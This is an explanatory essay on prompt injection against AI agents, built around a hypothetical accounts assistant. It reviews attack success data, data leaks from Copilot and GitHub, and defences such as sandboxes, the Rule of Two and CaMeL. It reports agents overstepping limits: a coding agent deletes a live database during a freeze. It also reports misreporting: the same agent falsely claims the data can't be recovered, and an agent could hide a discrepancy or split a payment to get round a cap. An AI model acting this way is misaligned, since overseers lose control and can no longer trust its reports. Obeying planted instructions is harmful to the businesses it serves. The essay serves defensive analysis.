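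The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. Without the concealment requirement, the rates were higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 1% to 3%. These higher figures are probably the better guide for a payments agent, because it does little for the wholesaler if the clerk reads in the summary that £2,340 has just gone to a new account.

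Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn, because the attackers had more information than usual. Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to cause. An attacker emailing the wholesaler would have to guess what the clerk had asked for and which tools the assistant had.

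Calling the competition's average attack success rates an "upper bound" is probably too strong, because the participants had varying levels of experience. A better attacker can succeed much more often against the same model. In OpenAI's own copy of the competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. A criminal with a comparable tool would face a much weaker defence than the average rates suggest.

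The results show that developers have some control over robustness. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score about 85% on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and attack success rates was weak and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model family and its training affect robustness more than capability does. If so, developers whose models have high attack success rates could lower them, which supports the vendors-first case. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the co-authors, so they helped judge their own companies' products, but the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

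Models share some weaknesses that training has not removed. When the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An assistant's vendor therefore can't count on an attack failing just because it switches to another developer's model or runs a second model alongside the first.

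### From one attempt to many

A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker can send a hundred emails for almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 39% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). If each attempt has an 8.5% chance, ten attempts give the attacker about a 59% chance.

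Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can badly overstate or understate the risk. It overstated the risk in Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent operating a graphical interface, according to system card figures reported by VentureBeat, a technology news site. Without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 86% after ten tries and nearly 100% after 200. The actual figure after 200 was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

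The likely explanation is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If an attack always works in two of ten scenarios and never works in the other eight, the average success rate is 20% on the first attempt and still 20% after two hundred. Repeated attempts help an attacker only in scenarios where the same attack sometimes works and sometimes fails. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, so an adopter would need to know which kind of situation its own agent faced.

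The formula understates the risk when attackers learn from their failures. In Gray Swan's competition, successes against several models rose sharply at certain points, which Dziemian and colleagues link to participants discovering a template and reusing it. When the researchers reran the attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models against the same models, at least half worked again. An attacker who gets a planted instruction past the accounts assistant therefore has a better than 0.5% chance when reusing it. The attacker can also send the same email to the vendor's other customers, with a much better chance of success wherever the setup is similar.

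### Attacks designed for the defence

Low attack success rates can also reflect weak testing. Researchers often test a new defence with attacks written before it existed, but a real attacker can study the defence first. Attacks designed or adjusted after studying the defence are called adaptive attacks, and they are a fairer test of a product that criminals can buy.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks tuned to each one. The defences included special training, marks around untrusted text and classifiers that screened inputs. The researchers tried an attack, scored how close it came to succeeding, then revised it and tried again. They used several automated search methods as well as human testers. Their attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had near-zero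 attack success rates in their original evaluations.

This result should make buyers suspicious of any defence whose only evidence is a low score on old attacks. It is weaker evidence of how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers many tries and a good knowledge of each defence, and tested whether a determined attacker could eventually succeed. Their 90% is therefore not comparable with the competition's 0.5%, which is a rate per attempt. A small wholesaler is also unlikely to attract an attacker willing to spend weeks on it. But the vendor is a more attractive target than any one of its customers, because an attack that works on the assistant may work on all of them.

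Adaptive attacks also make test results go out of date. Dziemian and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues' work as a reason to keep holding competitions, and they plan to update their results every quarter.

### The models of 2026

Developers' own reports show that attack success rates fell steeply during 2026. The table gives the rates from three tests, each comparing an older model with a newer one from the same company.

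| Test | Older model | Newer model | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated GPT-Red attacks | Predecessor: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% | Average success against the model |
| Gray Swan attacks, in OpenAI's results | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% | At least one success in 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan attacks, in Anthropic's results | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% | Success after 15 attempts |

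Only figures in the same row can be fairly compared, because OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from competition rounds in early 2026, with its safeguards switched on, and Anthropic may have used different attacks or safeguards. GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% also measures something different from Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% in the original competition. Astra's figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts with stored attacks succeeds, while Gemini's is the success rate of single attempts by people inventing new attacks.

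All three rows show large improvements. By OpenAI's own measure, attackers became about 18 times less likely to succeed. On Gray Swan's attacks, the success rate fell by about two thirds for OpenAI and by slightly less for Anthropic. The Decoder, a technology news site that reported Anthropic's figures, adds that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 scenarios where the agent used a web browser. So the competition's finding that every model failed at least sometimes does not hold for every test since.

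No attack succeeded in the 129 test scenarios, but attacks could still succeed in others. Testers chose the scenarios rather than sampling them at random, and attackers will look for situations the testers missed. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, the result would show only that fewer than about 2.3% of such scenarios were vulnerable, with 95% confidence.

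The best scores also come from the tests that most resemble training. OpenAI trains and tests its models against GPT-Red, so the 0.21% result may partly reflect familiarity with one style of attack. The same model did noticeably worse against Gray Swan's attacks, but the two measures differ too much to tell how much of the gap is due to familiarity. Gray Swan's set is not entirely independent either, because the organisers give each developer the attacks that succeeded against its models so that it can improve those models. This is a sensible way to make models safer, but a falling score on stored attacks may exaggerate the improvement against new ones.

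An adopter also has to know which model its agent runs on. Bao reports that in October OpenAI scored GPT-6 Sol, the model that business customers get in ChatGPT, at 97.13% against indirect attacks, and GPT-6 Luna, the free version, at 95.80%. Those scores mean that about one attack in 35 succeeded against Sol and one in 24 against Luna. Against direct attacks, Sol scored 99.99%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar gap between direct and indirect attacks for the previous generation. A vendor that advertises the direct score to a company like the wholesaler would be citing the wrong figure, because the main danger there comes from suppliers' emails, which are a route for indirect attacks.

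New releases also don't always improve on earlier ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI adjusted how November's GPT-6.2 models refuse dangerous requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. Jailbreaking is different from planting instructions, but the episode shows that a model can lose robustness while gaining other abilities. If the developer replaces the model behind the accounts assistant, the vendor needs to rerun its injection tests.

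### Repeated leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot

Tests measure models, but customers use finished products with several defences around the model. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's email and documents, is a useful case because Microsoft is rich and has a large security team. Researchers found ways to steal data from it in both 2025 and 2026.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let an outsider take data through Copilot without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed it, but in June 2026 researchers disclosed another Copilot flaw, SearchLeak. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more ways an attacker could use an email to steal data, again without any action by the user. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, a security company that sells protection for AI agents. Microsoft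 had fixed all three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and no attackers are known to have used them.

In EchoLeak and ReLeak, the boundary between an outsider's text and the company's private data failed. Copilot needs to read both, because an employee asking about a project wants an answer that draws on client emails as well as internal files. The limits on where Copilot could send information also failed, which let the stolen data leave the company. Both boundaries were inside a service that Microsoft runs, so only Microsoft could close the routes the attacks used, though a customer could have reduced the damage by restricting which files Copilot could read.

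Optimists can fairly say that the system worked, because researchers found the flaws before any known attacker did, and Microsoft repaired the ReLeak flaws for every customer before Simonovich published. The vendors-first writers have this kind of central repair in mind.

It is more worrying that each repair closed only one route, and researchers then found another into the same kind of data. Willison saw the same pattern across many products in 2025. Three disclosures are too few to show whether such flaws are becoming rarer, especially since a well-known product attracts more researchers. But they show that a customer could install every update, follow the vendor's advice and still be exposed until somebody found the next route.

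### What a low rate is worth

The improvement in models can prevent large losses when a vendor has many customers. Suppose an attacker sends one email to each of the accounts assistant's 1,000 customers, hoping to divert a payment of £2,340. If 8.5% of the emails work, customers lose £198,900 in total, compared with £11,700 if 0.5% work. The vendor might achieve that reduction just by renting a more robust model.

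Those figures are averages, but an attacker could test emails on a copy of the assistant and send one that already works. If it succeeded with half the customers, in line with the competition's reruns, customers would lose £1.17 million in a morning. Their setups differ, so the real figure would probably be lower, but the average doesn't show that customers of the same product can all fail at once. The vendor is the only company that might notice the same strange email arriving at hundreds of businesses and block it.

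How far to trust a model's record of resisting attacks depends on what the agent can do. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which about 6,000 attempts to make an email agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 reveal a secret all failed. Willison was sceptical about vendors' defences in 2025 but now thinks training appears to make these attacks much harder. If future attempts resembled those 6,000, the success rate would very likely be below 0.05%. Willison still advises against using an agent wherever an injection could cause irreversible damage, because the failed attempts do not guarantee that nobody will find a successful attack.

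Developers can make planted instructions fail far more often, and it is reasonable to expect this of them because nobody else can do it. They cannot yet promise that such instructions will always fail. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Dziemian and colleagues reach a similar view, and want designers to restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from steering them. A company could reasonably rely on a robust model to sort invoices or draft replies for a clerk to check, where a rare mistake would take a few minutes to fix. A transfer to a new bank account may be impossible to recover, so it needs a check that works even when the model follows a planted instruction.

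## Whether limits outside the model can contain a misled agent

Suppose the hidden note has misled the model behind the accounts assistant, and the model now requests a payment of £2,340 to the attacker's account and a reply with ten confidential invoices attached. Other software has to carry out these requests, and it can block them.

A deterministic control is a limit that ordinary code enforces whatever the model decides, such as the wholesaler's £5,000 cap. A second model that judges whether a payment looks suspicious doesn't qualify, because an attacker might fool that model as well. Deterministic controls suit tasks whose rules someone can write in advance. Companies buy agents partly to handle tasks that can't be specified this way, so most of these controls make agents somewhat less useful.

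### Sandboxes and outbound traffic

In a sandbox, the operating system checks each attempt to open a file or connect to a network against a list of what the agent may reach. The model can request a connection to any address, but if the address isn't on the list, the connection fails.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a thorough example. GitHub stores companies' code in projects called repositories, and its Agentic Workflows start a coding agent automatically when something happens in a repository, such as a user reporting a bug. The engineers assumed that the agent would try to read things it shouldn't and would misuse every channel it had. They arranged its work like this:

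1. The agent runs in its own container, a sealed-off part of the machine. It can read most of the machine's files but not change them, and some files are hidden from it.
2. A firewall blocks internet traffic to any destination that isn't on a list.
3. Requests to the model go through a separate program, which adds the key for the model service. Another program holds the credentials for tools. The agent never has these keys, so a planted instruction can't get it to reveal them.
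4. While it runs, the agent can't change anything on GitHub. It puts its proposed changes in a queue.
5. When the agent has finished, ordinary software checks the queue. It discards any kind of change the adopter hasn't allowed, enforces a maximum number, and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses.

Even this design is a compromise, because coding agents need compilers, scripts and much of the machine's existing setup. GitHub therefore gave the container read access to the machine and hid selected parts, instead of starting with an empty container.

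A sandbox also protects only what passes through it, which leaves out the tools that users add to Codex. Microsoft (2026) found a similar gap in Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs a coding agent inside GitHub. The product hid credentials from the commands that the agent ran, but not from its separate file-reading tool, which could reach a key for Anthropic's model service. Anthropic closed the gap after Microsoft reported it. An adopter could hardly have found this gap by reading the settings page, and only the vendor could repair it, as with the limits behind the Copilot leaks.

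The adopter still has to decide what goes on the lists. In October, GitHub (2026) released a sandbox for its Copilot coding assistant that runs on developers' own computers. Employers can require it and set limits on files, networks and credentials, and their developers cannot weaken those limits. This division seems sensible because the vendor builds the mechanism once and each employer decides what its own staff need.

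A sandbox would do less for the accounts assistant. It could stop the assistant from uploading invoices to an unknown website, but the fraudulent payment would go through the payment tool and the stolen invoices through the mailbox, both of which the job requires. The vendor would have to restrict the tools themselves. For example, it could build a reply tool that can't attach files, which would keep the ten invoices inside the company with little inconvenience to the wholesaler.

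### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

If the assistant signs in as the clerk, it can do everything the clerk can, and the payment log records its actions under the clerk's name. OpenAI recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person who requested the work but separate from that person's login. The wholesaler could then see which payments the assistant made, and could shut it off without locking out the clerk.

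A separate identity is of limited use if the agent holds a permanent key. The wholesaler's payment key works at any hour, for any payment up to £5,000, for whoever has a copy. OpenAI describes credentials that a company issues for one task, which at the wholesaler might work as follows:

1. The clerk asks the assistant to process the day's invoices. The wholesaler's login system issues a task token, a digital pass that names the clerk, the assistant and the permitted purpose.
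2. To look up an order, the harness exchanges this token for a credential that can only read the order database and expires after a few minutes.
3. To make a payment, the harness requests a different credential, which works only in the payment system and only for paying invoices.
4. When the task ends, any credentials that are still valid expire.

A stolen copy of the payment credential would stop working within hours. But this expiry would not stop a fraudulent payment prompted by the hidden note, because the right agent would make the request during the right task with a valid credential. Hardy's compiler likewise had valid permission to write to the billing file it overwrote. To prevent this kind of misuse, the credential would have to specify the account that may receive the money as well as the system that sends it.

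Short-lived credentials are less suited to recurring work. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many people want agents for tasks such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, and an agent that needs fresh permission each morning is less appealing. The systems the agent connects to must also accept such credentials. If the wholesaler's payment provider issues only permanent keys, the vendor can at least keep the key in a separate service, as GitHub does, so that the model never handles it.

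When something goes wrong, the wholesaler has to both stop the agent and cancel its credentials. OpenAI warns that ending a task can leave a valid token with another service, while cancelling a credential does not stop work already under way. Customers therefore need vendors to provide a way to cancel credentials as well as a "stop" button.

### Checks at the system being changed

The payment system is the last software that can refuse the transfer. It currently checks the key and the amount. It could also check that the receiving account matches the one in the supplier's record, that the payment matches an open purchase order, and that nobody has already paid that order. The £2,340 transfer would then fail the account check, even if the note had completely fooled the model. The £1,200 subscription renewal would also fail, because it has no purchase order.

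OpenAI advises putting a control as close as possible to the effect it limits. In its coding example, an attacker plants instructions to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test, and an agent reads them while fixing a bug. The repository's rules block both changes, and the agent is allowed to propose a fix but not to add it to the product. The attacker may waste some of the agent's time but gets nothing into production.

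This kind of check fails if the assistant can edit the supplier record, because an attacker can have it change the bank details first and request the payment afterwards, and both steps will look correct. The wholesaler therefore has to prevent the assistant from editing that record. This also protects against the poisoned notes in the assistant's memory, since the payment system would use the account number on record instead of the one in the notes.

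Permissions can widen without anyone at the wholesaler deciding that they should. An update may let a tool change data it could previously only read. OpenAI wants such new powers to stay switched off until their owner in the adopting company has reviewed them. Vendors would have to make that the default, because few small businesses read release notes.

### GitLost and access set too wide

In July 2026 researchers at Noma Labs showed that an agent can leak private data even when it runs inside a careful design. Levi's *GitLost* describes the flaw, which they found in the GitHub workflows. Noma sells security products for agents and ran the demonstration on its own repositories. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue, which is a public message about a project. The agent could read the issue, reply with a public comment, and read the organisation's other repositories, including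 private ones. Someone with no account in the organisation could plant instructions in an issue. The agent followed the planted instructions and published the contents of a private file.

The attack did nothing that most of GitHub's protections would block. It did not need a stolen key or a connection to an unlisted site, and the workflow allowed the comment it used. Software that removes passwords from comments would not recognise an ordinary private document, because the text looks like any other. The model's own guardrails should have blocked the request, but the researchers got past them.

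The workflow's permissions were the main weakness. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) treats the leak as a case of excessive permissions, and GitHub's documentation partly supports this. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, an agent can by default read only its own repository and public ones, so somebody in the organisation has to authorise access to other private repositories. GitHub also states that the stage that queues and filters changes does not protect against permissions assigned wrongly during setup.

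But a vendor's defaults affect how easily an adopter makes that mistake. GitHub had a setting for which repositories the agent's tools could read, and leaving it blank allowed all of them. An adopter who issued a broad credential to solve one problem and never came across this setting would have given the agent access to everything the credential could open. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* recommends a type of credential with finer limits and automatic replacement, which would have reduced the exposure, but only for adopters who found that advice.

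Ordinary software can check whether a repository is private and a comment is public, and can refuse to move text from one to the other. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* was therefore too pessimistic about the leak when it reported that the flaw had no fix in code, though it was right about the model's tendency to follow planted text. It also reported that Noma had proposed a warning in the documentation and that GitHub had not added it. In a code change of 12 July, GitHub added a setting that lets adopters opt out of protections against this kind of private-to-public flow. The workflows' strict security mode rejects a blanket opt-out. The timing may be a coincidence, because the change does not mention GitLost and GitHub had said in March that it was planning controls based on whether data was public or private.

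According to Cross's *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (2026), nobody had confirmed a real attack as of September. GitHub made the workflows generally available on 28 October (Rojas, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, 2026). The workflows start with read-only access, and separate jobs with their own permissions make the changes. These protections do not cover workflows that the adopter allows to make changes directly, or jobs the adopter writes itself, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026).

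People who build agents should have expected this. In 2025, Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* discussed a similar leak through GitHub's connector for AI models. That leak also began with a public issue and ended with private information made public. Willison found that the connector alone supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

### The Rule of Two

An obvious response is never to let one agent have all three parts of the trifecta. If the GitLost workflow had been unable to read private repositories, the planted instruction would have had nothing private to publish. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

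- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three in a single session should not work without supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

Meta's C is broader than the third part of the trifecta because it includes changing things as well as sending data out, so the rule covers the fraudulent payment, which the trifecta misses.

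Removing a property always costs something, and the cost depends on the job. Meta works through an email assistant that summarises and answers a user's messages. The same choices look like this for the wholesaler:

| Property removed | Meta's email assistant | The accounts assistant | What the wholesaler gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: untrustworthy input | Reads mail only from trusted senders | Takes invoices only from suppliers it trusts | Invoices from new or unknown suppliers |
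| B: sensitive access | Works in a test environment without private data | Reads invoices, but not purchase orders or the payment system | Nearly everything it bought the assistant for |
| C: outside effects | Sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft | Prepares payments and replies for the clerk to release | Some of the time saved |

Removing C is clearly the best choice here. For a research agent that browses the web, Meta removes B by running the browser without the user's logins and limiting the private information the agent gets. For an internal coding agent that has to change live systems quickly, Meta removes A by filtering out material from untrusted authors. So the rule forbids few agents outright, but it often limits an agent to proposing actions rather than taking them.

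Meta also allows an agent's capabilities to change during a session. An agent could search the web and then open internal files, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate before opening them. It must lose that ability first because any instruction planted in a web page it read would still be in its prompt when it opens the files.

A trusted sender does not guarantee a safe message. If a criminal takes over the packaging supplier's mailbox, the planted note comes from an address the wholesaler has dealt with for years. Memory causes a similar problem, because a note the assistant saved from a supplier's email can later look like the company's own data. A vendor that starts a new session to comply with the rule therefore has to keep the "untrusted" label on anything the old session saved.

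Meta says the rule does not address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design that follows it can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. This last limitation is serious because human approval is the main way the rule allows an agent to have all three properties.

### Approval by a person

Approval usually means that the harness pauses before an action, shows it to someone and waits for an answer. It can catch problems that no rule covers. For example, the clerk may know that the packaging supplier closed last week, which isn't in any database. Approval also works against both of the wholesaler's losses, the attacker's payment and the subscription.

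But the clerk has to look at what the system shows. The Frontier Model Forum worries that users ignore or click through some approval steps, which then create only an illusion of oversight. It also thinks reviewing every output becomes impractical when several agents work in parallel and influence one another.

Researchers have measured click-through much more thoroughly for web browsers than for agents. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown by Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users went past 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, and Firefox users went past 33%. For warnings about malicious software and phishing, the rate was about a quarter in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox. People therefore heed some warnings, and how often they heed them varies a great deal with the type and design of the warning. These percentages may not carry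 over to agents, because a browser warning interrupts someone who wants to reach a page, while a clerk is approving work that somebody asked for.

The number of requests probably matters as much as the design. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the assistant makes 40 payments a day, or 10,000 in a working year, and one of them is fraudulent. A clerk who has to review every payment must find it among 10,000. If 1% of payments involve a new bank account and only those need approval, the clerk sees about two a week, and one in 100 is fraudulent. The clerk could reasonably spend ten minutes on each, including a phone call to the supplier on a number already on file.

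Sandboxes can further reduce the number of permission requests, because an agent needn't ask about steps that can't do damage. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing cut these requests by 84% in its own use of its coding agent. Since October, GitHub (2026) has let developers use a language model to screen its Copilot assistant's requests to run commands, open files or visit web addresses. Requests that the model classifies as clearly safe go ahead, and the developer decides the rest. This should leave developers with fewer, more doubtful cases, but an attacker can try to make a harmful command look clearly safe. OpenAI rightly says that such advisory checks should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

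In an approval request, OpenAI wants reviewers to see the proposed effect, the system it touches and the destination, not just the name of a familiar tool. A reviewer is more likely to question "Pay £2,340 to an account this company has never paid before" than "Pay packaging supplier, invoice 1182". The harness or the payment system should write the request from the actual payment data, because a misled model could make the payment sound safe.

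The vendor has to make the agent pause for approval and show an accurate description of the action. The adopter has to decide which actions need approval, and assign the reviews to someone with the authority to refuse and enough time to check. If the wholesaler measures its clerk by invoices cleared per hour, the clerk will soon approve them without checking.

### CaMeL and the separation of plans from data

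The Rule of Two removes a capability because the model mixes instructions and data in a single prompt. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which keeps the capabilities and uses software around the model to try to separate instructions from data. CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier suggestion to use two models, one that plans and another that reads untrusted text.

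The planning model sees the clerk's request and the list of tools, but never the contents of an email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. For the day's invoices, a simplified version might be:

```
for email in todays_supplier_emails():
    invoice = extract(email, "order number, amount, account")
    order = find_order(invoice.order_number)
    if invoice.amount == order.amount:
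        pay(invoice.amount, invoice.account)
```

The `extract` step goes to the reading model, which has no tools. The hidden note may well mislead this model, but the model can only fill in an order number, an amount and an account. The instruction to attach ten invoices has no effect, because the program contains no such step and nothing in an email can add one.

The attacker can still influence the values. The reading model might take the new bank account from the note, and the program above would send the payment there. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, the software that carries out the program line by line, and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value made by combining two others inherits the labels of both. In a stricter mode, values also inherit labels from the conditions that led to them, so a payment that depends on an email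 carries that email's label even if the amount comes from somewhere else.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy written in ordinary code. The wholesaler's policy could require that an account number come from the supplier record. The account in the hidden note came from an email, so the interpreter would block the payment or refer it to the clerk. A mailbox policy could let each supplier receive only data it is allowed to read, which would protect the other suppliers' invoices even if a flawed plan included sending them.

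Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, some with planted instructions. Agents with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with security guarantees that follow from the design, compared with 84% for an undefended system. An earlier version of the paper reported 67%, so part of the original gap came from details that could be improved. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as ordinary tool use, which makes each task more expensive.

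Seven percentage points is a modest price for a limit that doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat defences that relied on a model noticing the attack, and CaMeL's policy check doesn't rely on that. The guarantee is narrower than it may sound, however. The Frontier Model Forum says that with CaMeL, untrusted data cannot silently hijack commands. This is true of the commands, but several other things can still go wrong:

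- The reading model can return false information. If the clerk asks for a summary of an email, planted text can make the summary say that someone has already confirmed the new bank details by phone.
- Information can leak through the program's behaviour. If the program replies to a supplier only when a confidential price is above £2,000, the supplier learns something from whether a reply arrives.
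- The policies can be wrong or missing. Somebody has to write one for each sensitive tool and keep it up to date.
- If the policies are too strict, the clerk gets a stream of approval requests and the problem of click-through returns.

The planning model also can't respond to what it hasn't seen. If a supplier writes that it has split an order into two deliveries and wants two payments, the program above finds that the amounts don't match and leaves the invoice for the clerk. A less protected agent might have worked out what to do. This limitation is tolerable for invoices, because most of them are alike, but it would be a much bigger problem for an agent that investigates complaints.

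Later research has tried to recover some of that flexibility. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which also attaches labels to data and checks them before tool calls. Its planner can keep planning as results come in, and FIDES hides untrusted content from it where possible. If the planner does read that content, its later actions carry the untrusted label, and the policy restricts them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) includes simpler designs. In one, the model only chooses from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results. This design would be limited but very safe for an assistant that answers questions such as "has my invoice been paid?"

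The approach reduces performance much more when an agent has to look at something before it can act. Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied it to agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The planner has to write every branch in advance, such as what to do if a login page appears. Their design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer tasks. They also found that an attacker who can't add new instructions can still alter what is on the screen so that the agent takes a branch that the plan permits but the situation doesn't call for.

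A vendor has to build a system like CaMeL into the harness, because a customer can't add it to a finished product. Both companies have to contribute to the policies. The vendor can supply a rule that account numbers never come from emails, but only the wholesaler knows which suppliers may receive which documents.

### The accounts assistant with every limit in place

The table assumes that the vendor and the wholesaler now do all of this. It lists each side's share and the main harm that each control does not prevent.

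| Control | Vendor's part | Wholesaler's part | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and outbound limits | Build them and cover every built-in tool | Approve destinations and any tools it adds | Harm through the mailbox or payment tool |
| Separate agent identity | Support it and record it in the logs | Create it and stop using staff logins | Bad payments, now with the right name on them |
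| Credentials for one task | Request them and keep them away from the model | Set the scope; choose a payment provider that accepts them | Misuse within the task |
| Checks in the payment system | Payment provider builds them; vendor connects to them | Set the rules and keep supplier records accurate | Payments that satisfy the rules |
| Rule of Two | Offer a mode that only prepares payments | Choose it, or supervise the agent | Mistakes, and approvals given without reading |
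| Approval by a person | Pause and describe the action truthfully | Choose the threshold and allow time | Errors the clerk doesn't notice |
| CaMeL or a similar design | Build it and supply basic policies | Add policies for its own data | False information, leaks through behaviour |

The attacker's £2,340 payment fails because the payment system has the packaging supplier's real account on record. The assistant can't send out the ten invoices because its reply tool can't attach files. Planted text can still affect the clerk's summary. It can also make the assistant skip or delay a genuine invoice, because a control that blocks bad actions doesn't prevent omissions. A supplier who waits an extra month for payment is harmed, though the harm is usually reversible.

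An attacker's best remaining route is probably to target the clerk instead of the model, with an ordinary email that contains no hidden text and says the supplier has changed banks. If the clerk updates the record without phoning the supplier, the wrong account will pass every later check. Criminals defrauded companies this way long before AI agents existed, and the controls around the agent don't protect the wholesaler against it.

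A false but plausible invoice is even harder to stop. Suppose the wholesaler allows invoices to exceed the purchase order by 5%, because delivery costs vary. A dishonest employee at the packaging supplier adds a "fuel surcharge" of £117 to the £2,340 invoice. The supplier and the order are genuine, the bank account matches the one on record, and the new total of £2,457 is exactly at the limit. The email contains no instructions to the model. CaMeL can trace the surcharge to the supplier's email, but it can't establish whether the lorry used more fuel. Forty such surcharges in a year would cost the wholesaler £4,680.

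The wholesaler could set the tolerance to zero, but then every legitimate surcharge would go to the clerk. Capping total surcharges per supplier, or having someone review them each month, would take less time. A clerk who handled the invoices might have wondered about the fourth surcharge in a row. The assistant treats each invoice as a separate task, so it will keep paying the surcharges unless the vendor or the wholesaler builds a check across invoices.

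## Harmful actions by agents that nobody attacked

The £1,200 subscription renewal, which follows an example of OpenAI's, did not require anyone to be dishonest, whereas the fuel surcharges required a dishonest employee at the packaging supplier. OpenAI objects to such a renewal because signing a contract has legal consequences, which puts it outside the job of processing invoices even when it would help.

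The clerk had asked the assistant to clear the week's backlog without specifying whether that included subscriptions. People interpret such requests using what they know about their employer, but an agent relies on its training and its prompt, and it can go wrong in several ways.

### How an agent goes wrong by itself

Sometimes the agent misinterprets the request. If the clerk asks it to "clear the old supplier queries", meaning answer them, it might delete them. It might also interpret the request correctly but take a shortcut. If the month's payments and the bank statement differ by £64, it could enter a £64 "adjustment" and report that the accounts balance. The report would be accurate, but the difference would still be unexplained.

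An agent can also work round a restriction. If the payment system rejects an £8,000 payment because of the £5,000 cap, the assistant might pay the invoice in two halves of £4,000, which the system would accept. The large payment would then go through without the human review that the wholesaler set the cap to ensure.

Training helps explain the shortcuts and workarounds. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the score depends only on finishing the task, an attempt that splits the payment scores higher than one that stops to ask. Customers like the resulting persistence, except when the obstacle is a rule. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model appeared to be the best-aligned the company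 had released, but it sometimes took worrying actions to get round obstacles, and its greater skill made it better at getting round restrictions.

Finally, an agent can behave differently on identical inputs. It might hold a doubtful invoice on Monday and pay an identical one on Tuesday. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running it usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. One different word early in a task can lead to a different tool call, and the later steps build on that call.

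### Two cases in ordinary use

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that the database could not be rolled back, but he recovered the data.

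Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep customers' development databases separate from their live ones. He said it was also working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. The false report about recovery deserves as much attention as the deletion, because a customer who believed it could have abandoned data that was still there.

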